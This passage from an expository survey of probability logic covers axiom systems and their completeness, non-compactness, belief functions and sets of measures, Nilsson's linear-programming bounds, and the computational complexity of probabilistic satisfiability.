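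- (r + x ≥ s + y ∧ t + y ≥ u + x) → r + t ≥ s + u;
- (r + t ≥ s + u ∧ u ≥ t) → r ≥ s.

The first principle lets one add two inequalities and cancel whatever appears on both sides of the result. The second lets one drop t from the larger side of an inequality and u from the smaller side when u is at least as large as t.

### A proof, line by line

If φ implies ψ, meaning that φ → ψ is a tautology, then φ should be at most as probable as ψ. The proof takes five lines.

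1. p(ψ ∧ φ) + p(ψ ∧ ¬φ) = p(ψ), by additivity.
2. p(ψ ∧ φ) = p(φ), by equivalence, because ψ ∧ φ is true in the same worlds as φ when φ implies ψ.
3. p(ψ ∧ ¬φ) ≥ 0, by non-negativity.
4. If lines 1, 2 and 3 hold, then p(ψ) ≥ p(φ). This is an instance of Ineq, from the arithmetical fact that x + y = z, x = u and y ≥ 0 together give z ≥ u.
5. p(ψ) ≥ p(φ), from lines 1 to 4 by propositional reasoning.

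Fréchet's lower bound on a conjunction, p(a ∧ b) ≥ p(a) + p(b) − 1, follows from the theorem just proved and the axioms. Additivity splits p(a) into p(a ∧ b) + p(a ∧ ¬b). The theorem gives p(a ∧ ¬b) ≤ p(¬b), and applying additivity to "true" and b, with the certainty and equivalence axioms, gives p(¬b) = 1 − p(b). So p(a) ≤ p(a ∧ b) + 1 − p(b), which rearranges to the bound.

### Why no valid formula is missing

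Soundness is easy, since each axiom is true under every distribution and modus ponens preserves truth. Completeness takes an argument, and the idea is to turn a formula about belief into a question about the solutions of linear inequalities. The following example goes through the steps for the valid formula

(p(a) ≥ 0.7 ∧ p(b) ≥ 0.6) → p(a ∧ b) ≥ 0.3.

Because the formula is valid, no distribution satisfies its negation, which asserts p(a) ≥ 0.7, p(b) ≥ 0.6 and p(a ∧ b) < 0.3 together. It is enough to show that the axioms refute this negation. (A negation that contains disjunctions divides into several conjunctions like this one, and the axioms have to refute each of them.)

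A complete description is a conjunction that contains each atom or its negation, so it is true in exactly one world. With two atoms there are four: a ∧ b, a ∧ ¬b, ¬a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ ¬b. Additivity and equivalence prove that the probability of any formula is the sum of the probabilities of the complete descriptions that imply it. Write x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ for those four probabilities, in the order just given. The negation becomes

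x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.7, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0.6, x₁ < 0.3.

We can also prove from the probability axioms that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1 and that none of the four is negative, so we add these conditions to the system.

The enlarged system has no solution, because any solution would be a belief distribution that satisfies the negation of a valid formula. Direct calculation also shows this. Adding the first two inequalities gives 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.3, and subtracting the total leaves x₁ − x₄ ≥ 0.3. Since x₄ is not negative, x₁ is at least 0.3.

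Since this system has no solution, the statement that its inequalities don't all hold is true for all real numbers. Replacing the variables in that statement with probability terms therefore gives an instance of Ineq. The added conditions are theorems, so we can refute the negation of the original formula by propositional reasoning, which proves the formula.

The same steps work for every valid formula. They also show why four probability axioms suffice, because once each term concerns a single world, a distribution only has to be non-negative and sum to 1. The method also works for languages that put other kinds of expressions inside the probability terms. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) uses it for a logic of simulation programs, treating each conditional statement inside a probability term as an atom.

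The proof relies on Ineq for all the arithmetic. Ibeling and colleagues do this arithmetic explicitly, by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. To remove x₁, for instance, they pair each inequality that bounds it from below with each one that bounds it from above, and keep only what the pair implies about the other unknowns. If the system has no solution, repeating this eventually produces a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Their first principle above allows the adding and cancelling that each elimination needs.

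### Infinitely many premises

The completeness proof handles one formula at a time. Logicians usually prefer a method that handles all formulas at once. They take sets of formulas that are consistent, meaning that no contradiction is provable from them, enlarge these sets until nothing more fits, and use the results as the worlds of a single large model. As Halpern and Pucella explain, that method breaks down here. Consider the set containing

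p(a) > 0, p(a) ≤ 1, p(a) ≤ 1/2, p(a) ≤ 1/3, p(a) ≤ 1/4, …

Any finite part of this set is satisfiable. For example, if the smallest bound in the part is 1/1000, a distribution with P(a) = 1/1000 satisfies every formula in it. No distribution satisfies the whole set, because no real number is positive and at most 1/n for every n. A logic is compact if a set of formulas is satisfiable whenever all its finite parts are, so this logic is not compact.

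The failure limits what a proof system with finite proofs can derive. No distribution satisfies the whole set, so the set entails every formula, including a contradiction. But a finite proof uses only finitely many premises, and some distribution satisfies those, so a sound system cannot derive a contradiction from them. A system is weakly complete if it proves every valid formula, and strongly complete if it can derive every consequence of every set of premises, including infinite sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the system of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo as weakly complete, and no sound system with finite proofs can be strongly complete for this language.

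The system can derive every conclusion that follows from finitely many premises. If the premises entail a conclusion, the conditional from their conjunction to that conclusion is valid, and the system proves it. The system is therefore sufficient for an agent who can list all its opinions about probabilities. It fails to derive an entailed conclusion only when infinitely many premises approach a limit that no finite number of them reaches, as when p(a) ≥ 0.49, p(a) ≥ 0.499, p(a) ≥ 0.4999 and so on together entail p(a) ≥ 0.5.

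### Removing the sums

Removing the sums, which make the language so expressive, does not solve the problem. In *The Modal Logic of Probability*, Heifetz and Mongin use only thresholds as basic formulas, and they allow nesting, which they need for the type spaces of game theory. The troublesome set above uses only thresholds, so it can be written in their language too, and they accept weak completeness as the most that can be achieved with finite proofs.

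Dropping sums makes the axioms harder to find. Principles for particular numbers must replace the single additivity equation. One such principle is that if φ ∧ ψ has probability at least r and φ ∧ ¬ψ has probability at least s, then φ has probability at least r + s. Robert Aumann proposed a list of such principles in 1995. Heifetz and Mongin show that the list is sound but incomplete, because it does not prove the corresponding principle for upper limits. For example, if a ∧ b has probability at most 0.4 and a ∧ ¬b has probability at most 0.3, then a has probability at most 0.7.

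Their remedy is an axiom based on counting. If two lists of formulas have equally many true members in every world, then the probabilities of the formulas in each list have the same sum. For example, the pair a, b and the pair a ∧ b, a ∨ b each have two true members in the world where a and b are both true, one in each world where only one of them is true, and none in the world where neither is. So if p(a) ≥ 0.7, p(b) ≥ 0.6 and p(a ∨ b) ≤ 0.9, then p(a ∧ b) ≥ 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.4. The axiom allows every inference of this form, for lists of any length. It is close to the condition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found missing from de Finetti's laws for comparisons.

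Heifetz and Mongin called their solution roundabout and left open whether a simpler system would do. Zhou (2007), in *Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces*, keeps short additivity principles and adds a rule: if "γ implies that φ has probability at least s" is a theorem for every s below r, then "γ implies that φ has probability at least r" is also a theorem. As stated, the rule has infinitely many premises. Zhou proves that one premise is enough if s is close enough to r, and that the form of γ and φ determines how close it must be. This works because the rule applies only to theorems. The rule does not restore strong completeness, since the premises p(a) ≤ 1/n in the troublesome set are not theorems.

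### Infinitely long proofs

The trouble arises because proofs are finite, so one solution is to allow infinite proofs. Ognjanović and Rašković did this in 1999 by adding a rule with infinitely many premises. *A Probabilistic Approach to Default Reasoning* (Rašković, Ognjanović and Marković) states the rule as follows: from β → p(α) ≥ s − 1/k for every whole number k, infer β → p(α) ≥ s. The rule applies to premises as well as theorems. In the troublesome set, the formulas p(a) ≤ 1/k are equivalent to p(¬a) ≥ 1 − 1/k, so the rule yields p(¬a) ≥ 1, which contradicts p(a) > 0. The set is now inconsistent as well as unsatisfiable, and the system is strongly complete for the language of thresholds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Perović and colleagues gave a strongly complete system for a language with sums and products in 2008.

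Nobody can write out such a proof or check it line by line, which defeats much of the purpose of having proofs. The rules still describe exactly what follows from infinite sets of premises. Rašković and colleagues add that infinitary rules need not make a logic undecidable, and that similar logics have mechanical tests for validity.

Their own paper also allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than 1/n for every n. "If β, then usually α" can then be read precisely as "the probability of α given β is infinitely close to 1". The troublesome set also becomes satisfiable, because P(a) can be an infinitesimal ε. But the language now has names for infinitesimals, so it can express a similar set in which P(a) is not 0 but is less than ε, ε², ε³ and so on. Every finite part of this set is satisfiable but the whole is not, so they still need infinitary rules.

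### Finitely many values

The remaining option is to restrict the probabilities themselves. *Specifying and Reasoning about Uncertain Agents* (de Carvalho Ferreira, Fisher and van der Hoek, 2007) fixes a finite set of allowed values. The set must contain 0 and 1. If it contains x, it must also contain 1 − x, so that negations have allowed values. If it contains x and y, it must also contain x + y unless the sum exceeds 1. The values must therefore be evenly spaced, as in 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Epistemic graphs later use a similar restriction for beliefs in arguments.

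Under the characteristic axiom, a probability above one allowed value is at least the next one. With tenths, p(a) > 0 implies p(a) ≥ 0.1. The formulas p(a) > 0 and p(a) ≤ 1/11 then contradict each other, so the troublesome set has an unsatisfiable subset with only two members. Compactness holds again, and proofs stay finite. The language can also express that a formula has some probability, as the disjunction p(a) = 0 ∨ p(a) = 0.1 ∨ … ∨ p(a) = 1. Heifetz and Mongin point out that their language cannot express this.

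It matters that the restriction falls on the values and not just on the numerals in the formulas. Zhou shows that strong completeness fails even when the language contains only finitely many numbers, as long as the probabilities may take any real value. An example without nesting, which mentions only 0, 1/2 and 1, shows how this can happen. Take atoms a, c and infinitely many others b₁, b₂, b₃, …, and suppose that:

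- a has positive probability;
- a and c exclude each other, and a ∨ c has probability 1/2;
- each bᵢ and c exclude each other, and bᵢ ∨ c has probability 1/2;
- no two of the bᵢ can be true together.

"Exclude each other" means here that the conjunction has probability 0. Every bᵢ must then have the same probability as a, which is 1/2 − P(c). Any finite number of bᵢ can meet this condition if that probability is small enough, but infinitely many cannot, because P(a) would have to be at most 1/n for every n, and therefore 0. If probabilities come only in tenths, the first eleven bᵢ already cause a contradiction.

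Allowing only finitely many values excludes some reasonable states of belief. With tenths, no agent can divide belief equally among three exclusive possibilities or treat a hundred-ticket lottery as fair. Formulas that rule out such states become valid, although nothing about rational belief supports them. A finer scale still excludes some of these states. Thousandths, for example, allow the fair lottery but not the three equal possibilities. This hardly matters when the probabilities come from a questionnaire with eleven boxes, but it is a distortion in a general theory of degrees of belief. Since people rarely reason from infinitely many premises, settling for weak completeness seems a smaller loss than restricting the values.

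### Is one exact number too much to ask?

All these systems assume that the agent assigns one real number to each formula. In *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, Halpern and Pucella note that many arguments have been made for probability as the only rational way to represent uncertainty. They reply that all these arguments rest on assumptions, and that perhaps the most controversial is that a single number can completely characterise the uncertainty of an event.

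Part of the objection is easy to answer. Ordinary linear weight formulas can leave many probabilities open, so they express someone else's incomplete knowledge of the agent's beliefs well. Vagueness in the beliefs themselves is harder to handle. In Halpern and Pucella's example, a bag holds 30 red marbles and 70 that are blue or yellow. Under any single distribution, blue and yellow have a total probability of 0.7, so the axioms prove that at least one of them has probability 0.35 or more. An agent who thinks the evidence supports neither colour to any positive degree cannot accept this, and needs a different semantics without additivity.

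#### Sets without a measure

One can let the agent assign numbers only where the evidence supplies them. In the marble example, "red" gets 0.3 and "blue or yellow" gets 0.7, but "blue" and "yellow" get no number, because the sets of states where they are true are not measurable. So that every formula still has a truth value, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo let p(φ) denote the inner measure of φ, which is the measure of the largest measurable set inside ⟦φ⟧ (or, if there is no largest one, the least upper bound of the measures of such sets).

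The only measurable set inside "blue" is the empty set, so its inner measure is 0, and the same goes for "yellow". The inner measure of "blue or yellow" is 0.7. Additivity would require 0 + 0 = 0.7. What holds in its place is an inequality,

p(φ ∨ ψ) ≥ p(φ) + p(ψ) − p(φ ∧ ψ),

together with its counterparts for longer disjunctions. These start with the sum of the probabilities of the disjuncts, subtract those of the conjunctions of two, add those of the conjunctions of three, and so on. For an ordinary probability measure, each of these inequalities is an equation. One must also add p(false) = 0, which used to follow from additivity.

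#### Belief functions

The same laws define the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, whose theory of evidence was developed separately from this logic. On a finite set of worlds, we can picture a belief function as assigning portions of belief to sets of worlds, without having to divide each portion among the worlds in its set. In the marble example, it assigns 0.3 to {red} and 0.7 to {blue, yellow}. Belief in a formula is the sum of the portions whose sets contain only worlds where the formula is true. The inequality above holds because a portion can count toward belief in φ ∨ ψ without counting toward belief in either φ or ψ, as the 0.7 does when φ is "blue" and ψ is "yellow".

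Fagin and colleagues state that the non-measurable case corresponds exactly to reasoning about belief functions. When there are finitely many states, inner measure is a belief function whose portions of belief attach to the smallest non-empty measurable sets. Conversely, a belief function may attach portions to sets that overlap, such as half to {red, blue} and half to {blue, yellow}, whereas the smallest measurable sets never overlap. A structure can represent this belief function by including two states in which the marble is blue, one in a set with red and the other in a set with yellow, where each set has measure 1/2. The inner measure of every formula then equals the original degree of belief. Since formulas cannot distinguish the two blue states, the same formulas are satisfiable under both semantics, which therefore share one axiom system.

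#### Sets of probability measures

The agent may instead keep a set of probability measures. For the marbles, the set again has one measure for each possible proportion of blue to yellow. The upper probability of a formula is the least upper bound of its probabilities under these measures, and the lower probability is the greatest lower bound. Each determines the other, since the lower probability of φ is 1 minus the upper probability of ¬φ. For example, "not blue" has upper probability 1, so "blue" has lower probability 0.

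The table compares the readings. For the single measure it uses an even split between blue and yellow.

| What p(φ) denotes | Blue | Yellow | Blue or yellow | Axiom for combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability under one measure | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | additivity |
| inner measure | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | the inequalities for disjunctions |
| belief function | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | the inequalities for disjunctions |
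| upper probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | the covering axiom |

In this example the lower probabilities equal the values of the belief function. Dempster proved that every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of measures. The converse is false. Suppose two coins are each fair, but a hidden mechanism makes them either always match or always differ, and the agent doesn't know which. Let a be "the first coin lands heads" and b "the second coin lands heads". If the coins match, a ∧ b and a ∨ b both have probability 1/2. If they differ, a ∧ b has probability 0 and a ∨ b has probability 1. So the lower probabilities are 1/2 for a, 1/2 for b, 0 for a ∧ b and 1/2 for a ∨ b. A belief function with the first three values would have to give a ∨ b at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1.

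Sets of measures therefore need an axiom of their own. In Halpern and Pucella's system for upper probabilities it is the only change from the system of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, and it depends on counting how often a list of formulas covers a world. Suppose that at least k formulas on the list φ₁, …, φₘ are true in every world, and at least k + n of them are true in every world where φ is true. Then

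p(φ₁) + … + p(φₘ) ≥ k + n·p(φ).

To see why, take any single measure in the set. Each world contributes its probability once for every listed formula true there, so the probabilities of the listed formulas add up to at least k plus n times the probability of φ. The upper probabilities of the listed formulas are at least as large, so their sum also meets this bound. Since this holds for every measure in the set, the sum is at least k plus n times the upper probability of φ. For example, "blue" and "not blue" cover every world once, so their upper probabilities must total at least 1.

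Could a simpler axiom do the work? An obvious candidate concerns two events that exclude each other. The upper probability of their disjunction is at most the sum of their upper probabilities, and at least the upper probability of one plus the lower probability of the other. Halpern and Pucella show that this is too weak, using four measures on four worlds w, x, y and z:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
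| first measure | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| second measure | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| third measure | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| fourth measure | 3/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Each pair of worlds from w, x and y has upper probability 1/2, and the set {w, x, y} has 3/4. If we raise 3/4 to 0.8 and change nothing else, the new assignment still obeys the simpler law, but it is not the upper probability of any set of measures. The three pairs cover each of w, x and y twice, and their upper probabilities add up to 3/2, so the covering axiom limits {w, x, y} to half of that, which is 3/4.

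The completeness proof also gets harder. Under a single measure, the probabilities of the four complete descriptions of a and b determine all the others. Their upper probabilities do not. In the marble example, blue, yellow and their disjunction all have upper probability 0.7. The proof therefore needs an unknown for each of the 16 inequivalent formulas in a and b. The covering axiom also has infinitely many instances, because the same formula may occur on a list any number of times, but the proof can use only finitely many. Halpern and Pucella prove that some finite collection of instances is enough for any finite number of worlds, but their argument gives no estimate of its size. Satisfiability is still NP-complete, as it is for a single measure.

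*Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability* (Ding, Holliday and Icard, 2021) lets comparative operators quantify over a set of measures. If "φ is at least as probable as ψ" requires all the measures to agree, neither blue nor yellow is at least as probable as the other. De Finetti's condition that any two formulas are comparable then fails, which seems right for an agent who has no evidence about the proportion.

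Upper probabilities still don't capture everything about a set of measures. Suppose an agent has three measures, which give red, blue and yellow the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). A second agent has (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). For both agents, the probability of each colour ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, so they agree on the upper and lower probabilities of every event. But a bet that pays 2 for red, 1 for blue and nothing for yellow has a highest expected payoff of 1.3 for the first agent and 1.2 for the second. Halpern and Pucella therefore introduce another logic, whose terms denote expected values. They prove that it is strictly more expressive than the logic of likelihood when the semantics uses sets of measures, and equally expressive when the semantics uses a single measure or a belief function.

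## How are bounds on a belief computed, and how hard is the computation?

The axioms can prove that certain premises force P(b) to be at least 0.5, but someone has to propose the number 0.5 first. Nilsson's method computes such bounds. It treats the probability of each possible world as an unknown, writes one linear equation for each stated probability, and finds the smallest and largest values that the target probability can take.

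### Uncertain modus ponens

Suppose that the premises of modus ponens, a and a → b, are uncertain, with P(a) = 0.7 and P(a → b) = 0.8. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ be the probabilities of the worlds "both", "a only", "b only" and "neither". The two premises, together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, give three equations:

- x₁ + x₂ = 0.7;
- x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 0.8;
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1.

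None of the unknowns may be negative. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives x₂ = 0.2, and the first then gives x₁ = 0.5. The equations leave open how the other 0.3 divides between x₃ and x₄. Since P(b) = x₁ + x₃, belief in b is lowest, at 0.5, when "neither" receives all of the 0.3, and highest, at 0.8, when "b only" does. The same steps with letters in place of the numbers give Nilsson's general bounds:

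P(a) + P(a → b) − 1 ≤ P(b) ≤ P(a → b).

Suppes's theorem gives the same lower bound, because the premises' uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.5. It gives no upper bound.

Minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints is called linear programming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Theodore Hailperin and Nilsson with a general theorem about its use here. The premises may be intervals, such as "P(a) is between 0.6 and 0.7". If some distribution satisfies all the premises, the conclusion has best possible lower and upper bounds, which one can calculate from the logical structure of the sentences, and some distribution attains each bound. For example, if P(a) is between 0.6 and 0.7 and P(a → b) is between 0.8 and 0.9, then P(b) lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Every value in between is possible, because a weighted average of two distributions that satisfy the premises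 also satisfies them.

Nilsson's method needs only a way to test whether a finite set of sentences is consistent, so it also works for sentences with quantifiers. For example, it can bound the probability of "something is a Q" from the probabilities of "something is a P" and "every P is a Q". The lower bound has the same form as before, but the upper bound is now 1. In the propositional case, b cannot be more probable than a → b, because a → b is true whenever b is, whereas "something is a Q" can be true when "every P is a Q" is false.

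Sometimes the equations have no solution. For example, P(a) = 0.1 and P(a → b) = 0.5 are inconsistent, because a → b is true in every world where a is false, so its probability must be at least 0.9. Nilsson expected experts to supply inconsistent probabilities like these, and suggested replacing them with a nearby consistent set, perhaps by changing the user's probabilities more than the expert's.

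### Choosing one value from the interval

An interval from 0.5 to 0.8 may be too wide to act on. One way to get a single number is to choose the satisfying distribution with the greatest entropy, which spreads belief as evenly as the premises allow. In the modus ponens example, this distribution divides the free 0.3 equally between "b only" and "neither", so P(b) = 0.65.

That is the midpoint of the interval, but maximum entropy does not always give the midpoint. If the premises are P(a) = 0.7 and P(b) = 0.6, maximum entropy makes a and b independent and gives P(a ∧ b) = 0.42. The interval for a ∧ b runs from 0.3 to 0.6, so its midpoint is 0.45.

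The value 0.65 does not follow from the premises alone. It also depends on an assumption about how to spread belief, and a new premise can overturn it. Adding P(a ∨ b) = 0.9 to the modus ponens example fixes x₄ at 0.1 and x₃ at 0.2, so P(b) must be exactly 0.7. As Nilsson points out, a new premise can rule out distributions but never bring any back, so the interval can only shrink. An agent who reports the interval therefore never has to retract it later.

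### Why 2ⁿ worlds are not too many

Thirty atoms give more than a billion worlds, and so more than a billion unknowns. Nilsson thought exact calculation could become impractical with as few as a dozen sentences. One approximation he proposed keeps only the combinations of truth values close to the given probabilities. This makes the problem smaller, but leaving out worlds also leaves out distributions, so the calculated interval can be too narrow, and its ends are no longer guaranteed bounds.

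The basic problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any distribution satisfies the premises. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, study the version in which each premise gives the probability of a clause, which is a disjunction of atoms or their negations. For instance, no distribution satisfies P(a) = 0.8, P(b) = 0.3 and P(a ∨ b) = 0.6, because a ∨ b is at least as probable as a. A method for deciding satisfiability also yields bounds, since one can add the premise P(b) = q and test different values of q.

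Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a polynomial-time procedure can check. For propositional satisfiability, the certificate is a single world in which the formula is true. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

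Probabilistic satisfiability is in NP, although the obvious certificate, a satisfying distribution, takes 2ⁿ numbers to write down, each of which might have endless decimals. A short certificate exists because if k linear equations have a solution with no negative unknowns, they also have one in which at most k unknowns are positive.

For example, the premises P(a) = 0.7 and P(b) = 0.6, together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, give three equations in four unknowns. One solution gives all four worlds positive probability, with 0.4 for "both", 0.3 for "a only", 0.2 for "b only" and 0.1 for "neither". Subtracting the same amount from "both" and "neither" and adding it to "a only" and "b only" leaves P(a), P(b) and the total unchanged. When that amount is 0.1, "neither" drops to zero, and the premises are satisfied with only three positive worlds, at 0.3 for "both", 0.4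 for "a only" and 0.3 for "b only".

Whenever more than k worlds have positive probability, we can shift probability among them while keeping all k equations true. We continue the shift until one world's probability reaches zero, then repeat the process until at most k worlds have positive probability. Thirty atoms give about a billion worlds, and twenty stated probabilities give 21 equations, so if the premises are satisfiable, some distribution satisfies them with at most 21 worlds having positive probability.

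The argument extends to linear weight formulas, including those with negations and disjunctions. If a distribution satisfies a formula with k inequalities, one can shift belief between worlds until at most k + 1 have positive probability. The shifts leave the k weighted sums and the total unchanged, so every inequality keeps its truth value. Linear programming theory also lets one choose rational probabilities with reasonably few digits. Together, these facts give the small-model theorem: every satisfiable linear weight formula with rational coefficients has a satisfying distribution in which the number of worlds with positive probability, and the number of digits in each probability, are polynomial in the length of the formula.

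Such a distribution is a certificate, which one checks by working out which propositional formulas are true in each listed world, adding up the probabilities and testing the inequalities. Satisfiability of linear weight formulas is therefore in NP. It is also at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because φ is true in some world exactly when p(φ) > 0 is satisfiable. The problem is thus NP-complete, as Fagin and colleagues prove both for the case where all formulas correspond to measurable sets and for the general case. Validity and entailment are coNP-complete, so their short certificates are for "no" answers. For example, a distribution that satisfies the premises but not the conclusion shows that an entailment fails.

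### Hard problems with short clauses

Probabilistic and ordinary satisfiability are both NP-complete in general, but adding probabilities makes the problem harder for some restricted kinds of formula. When every clause has at most two literals, ordinary satisfiability has a polynomial-time algorithm, while Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that probabilistic satisfiability remains NP-complete.

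Their proof turns the problem of colouring a graph into a problem about probabilities. The question is whether one can colour each node red, green or blue so that no two connected nodes have the same colour, and this is NP-complete. For each node, introduce three atoms, one for each colour, and impose these conditions:

- each of the three atoms has probability 1/3;
- with probability 1, no node has two colours;
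- with probability 1, connected nodes do not share a colour.

Each condition concerns a single atom or a disjunction of two literals, such as "this node is not red or it is not green". A node's three colours exclude each other and their probabilities add up to 1, so every world with positive probability gives each node exactly one colour and therefore describes a correct colouring. Conversely, one can rotate the colours of a correct colouring to get two more, and assign probability 1/3 to each of the three worlds.

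The three probabilities of 1/3 ensure that a node has at least one colour. Without probabilities, this would require a clause with three literals. Replacing disjunctions with conjunctions does not make the problem easier, because giving "not red or not green" probability 1 is the same as giving "red and green" probability 0.

The same construction proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether given probabilities of literals and given conditional probabilities between literals are consistent.

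### Searching one world at a time

In practice one need not write out all 2ⁿ unknowns. Georgakopoulos and colleagues start from a method for proving a set of probabilities inconsistent by giving weights to the formulas. In the earlier example, where a has probability 0.8 and a ∨ b has 0.6, a gets weight 1 and a ∨ b gets weight −1. The weights of the true formulas add up to 0 or −1 in every world, so their average total is at most 0 under any distribution. But the stated probabilities would make it 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. By the duality theorem of linear programming, every inconsistent set of probabilities has such a proof, if one may also give a weight to a tautology.

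Checking such a proof means finding the world with the greatest total weight. When the formulas are clauses, this problem is MAXSAT, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that probabilistic satisfiability reduces to solving a series of MAXSAT problems. A practical version keeps a small set of worlds and repeatedly searches for a new one that would bring the probabilities closer to the stated values. MAXSAT is NP-complete even with two literals in each clause, but its solution is a single world, and there are many heuristics for finding one. Georgakopoulos and colleagues reported promising early computational results, but had no guarantee that the method would finish in polynomial time.

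There is a polynomial-time algorithm for sets of two-literal clauses whose graph is a tree. The graph has a node for each atom and an edge between any two atoms that occur in the same clause. In a tree, no chain of edges leads back to its starting point.

A chain of thirty atoms shows why this structure helps. Suppose each premise concerns only an atom and its neighbour. Four unknowns for each of the 29 neighbouring pairs are then enough, which makes 116 unknowns instead of about a billion, provided that pairs sharing an atom are required to give it the same probability. Any solution extends to a distribution over all thirty atoms, by fixing the first pair and then adding each later atom according to its probability given the one before.

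*Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) extends the idea to graphs that are only roughly like trees. Its variables may have more than two values, and its primal graph connects two variables when both occur in the same probability term. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, and a graph with an edge between every two of its n nodes has treewidth n − 1.

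Two theorems concern the satisfiability of sets of linear inequalities between probability terms. If only the treewidth of the graph is fixed, satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time, but the exponent may grow with the treewidth. If the number of values per variable is also fixed, the exponent stays the same and only a constant factor grows with the treewidth. The second theorem covers ordinary atoms, which have two values. Both proofs show that a satisfiable set has a model whose hidden variables follow the tree-like structure of the graph, and then use a linear programme to look for the probabilities. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the first theorem cannot be strengthened to match the second, and neither extends to formulas with products.

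The theorems apply to conjunctions of inequalities and are unlikely to extend to arbitrary linear weight formulas. Such formulas can require each atom to have probability 0 or 1, and can then express any propositional clause as a disjunction of statements such as p(a) = 1 and p(b) = 0. Each probability term contains a single atom, so the primal graph has no edges, but the problem is still as hard as propositional satisfiability.

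### What products cost

Part of the small-model theorem fails once formulas may multiply probabilities. A few worlds are still enough, since one can shift belief while keeping the value of every probability term fixed, but the numbers may no longer be short. Some formulas force a probability to be irrational, as in the earlier example with 1/√2, and even rational probabilities can be too long to write down. For example, let P(a₀) = 1/2, and require each later atom in a sequence to have the square of the previous atom's probability. After thirty squarings, the denominator has over a billion binary digits, although the formula is short.

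In *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, Milan Mossé, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard show that reasoning with these formulas is ∃ℝ-complete. The class ∃ℝ is named after the existential theory of the reals, and its defining problem is to decide whether any real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, the golden ratio satisfies the system x² − x − 1 = 0 and x > 1. A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if it can be translated into this one in polynomial time, and it is ∃ℝ-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Another ∃ℝ-complete problem is to find the fewest points from which one can see the whole of a polygon-shaped gallery.

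| The language allows | Example | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons | p(a) ≥ p(b) | NP-complete |
| weighted sums | p(a) − 2p(b) ≥ 0 | NP-complete |
| comparisons of conditional probabilities | p(b given a) ≥ p(d given c) | ∃ℝ-complete |
| sums and products | p(a ∧ b) = p(a)p(b) | ∃ℝ-complete |

∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had already shown that the language with products is NP-hard and in PSPACE, so the newer theorem settles where it lies between those limits. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, but ∃ℝ-complete problems have no known certificates of the kind NP requires.

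The third row is surprising because its language is as hard as the one with arbitrary sums and products, even though it has no visible arithmetic and cannot express everything that weighted sums can. The difficulty comes from comparing two unknown ratios. Comparing a conditional probability with a fixed number, as in "b has probability at least 0.5 given a", needs only a linear inequality. Satisfiability then stays NP-complete, which is a good reason to supply the number when possible.

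### Restricting the models

Statisticians often use a summation sign, which lets a short formula stand for a sum of exponentially many terms. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) studies languages that include one. In these languages, a satisfiable formula is no longer guaranteed to have a solution in which only a few worlds have positive probability. For example, if the language also allows products, a short formula can require the squared probabilities of all 2ⁿ worlds to add up to 1/2ⁿ. Only the uniform distribution satisfies this formula, so all 2ⁿ worlds must have positive probability.

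One way to reduce the complexity is to accept only small models, in which the number of worlds with positive probability is polynomial in the length of the formula. Bläser and colleagues show that, for purely probabilistic formulas with summation and products, the problem is then in a complexity class contained in PSPACE. But this restriction changes the problem, because a formula may have a large model and no small one.

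Another restriction, requiring the model to have a given graph, makes the problem harder. Researchers often use such a graph to represent what they know, or assume, about which variables influence which. Bläser and colleagues study this version of the problem. For probabilistic formulas with summation but without products, it is at least as hard as every problem in ∃ℝ. The graph can impose equations with products, even though the formulas contain none. For example, if the graph leaves a and b unconnected, they may have to be independent, and independence is an equation with a product. Adding a graph to the input never makes the general problem easier, because one of the permitted graphs connects every pair of variables and so excludes nothing.

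### Fuzzy logics as an alternative

Fuzzy probability logics have the same expressive power as linear weight formulas, so one might hope that they are easier to compute with. Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, use a logic called FP, in which the formula Pr(φ) has the value P(φ). The connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, a standard many-valued logic, combine these values:

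- ¬α has the value 1 minus the value of α;
- α ⊕ β has the sum of the two values, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1;
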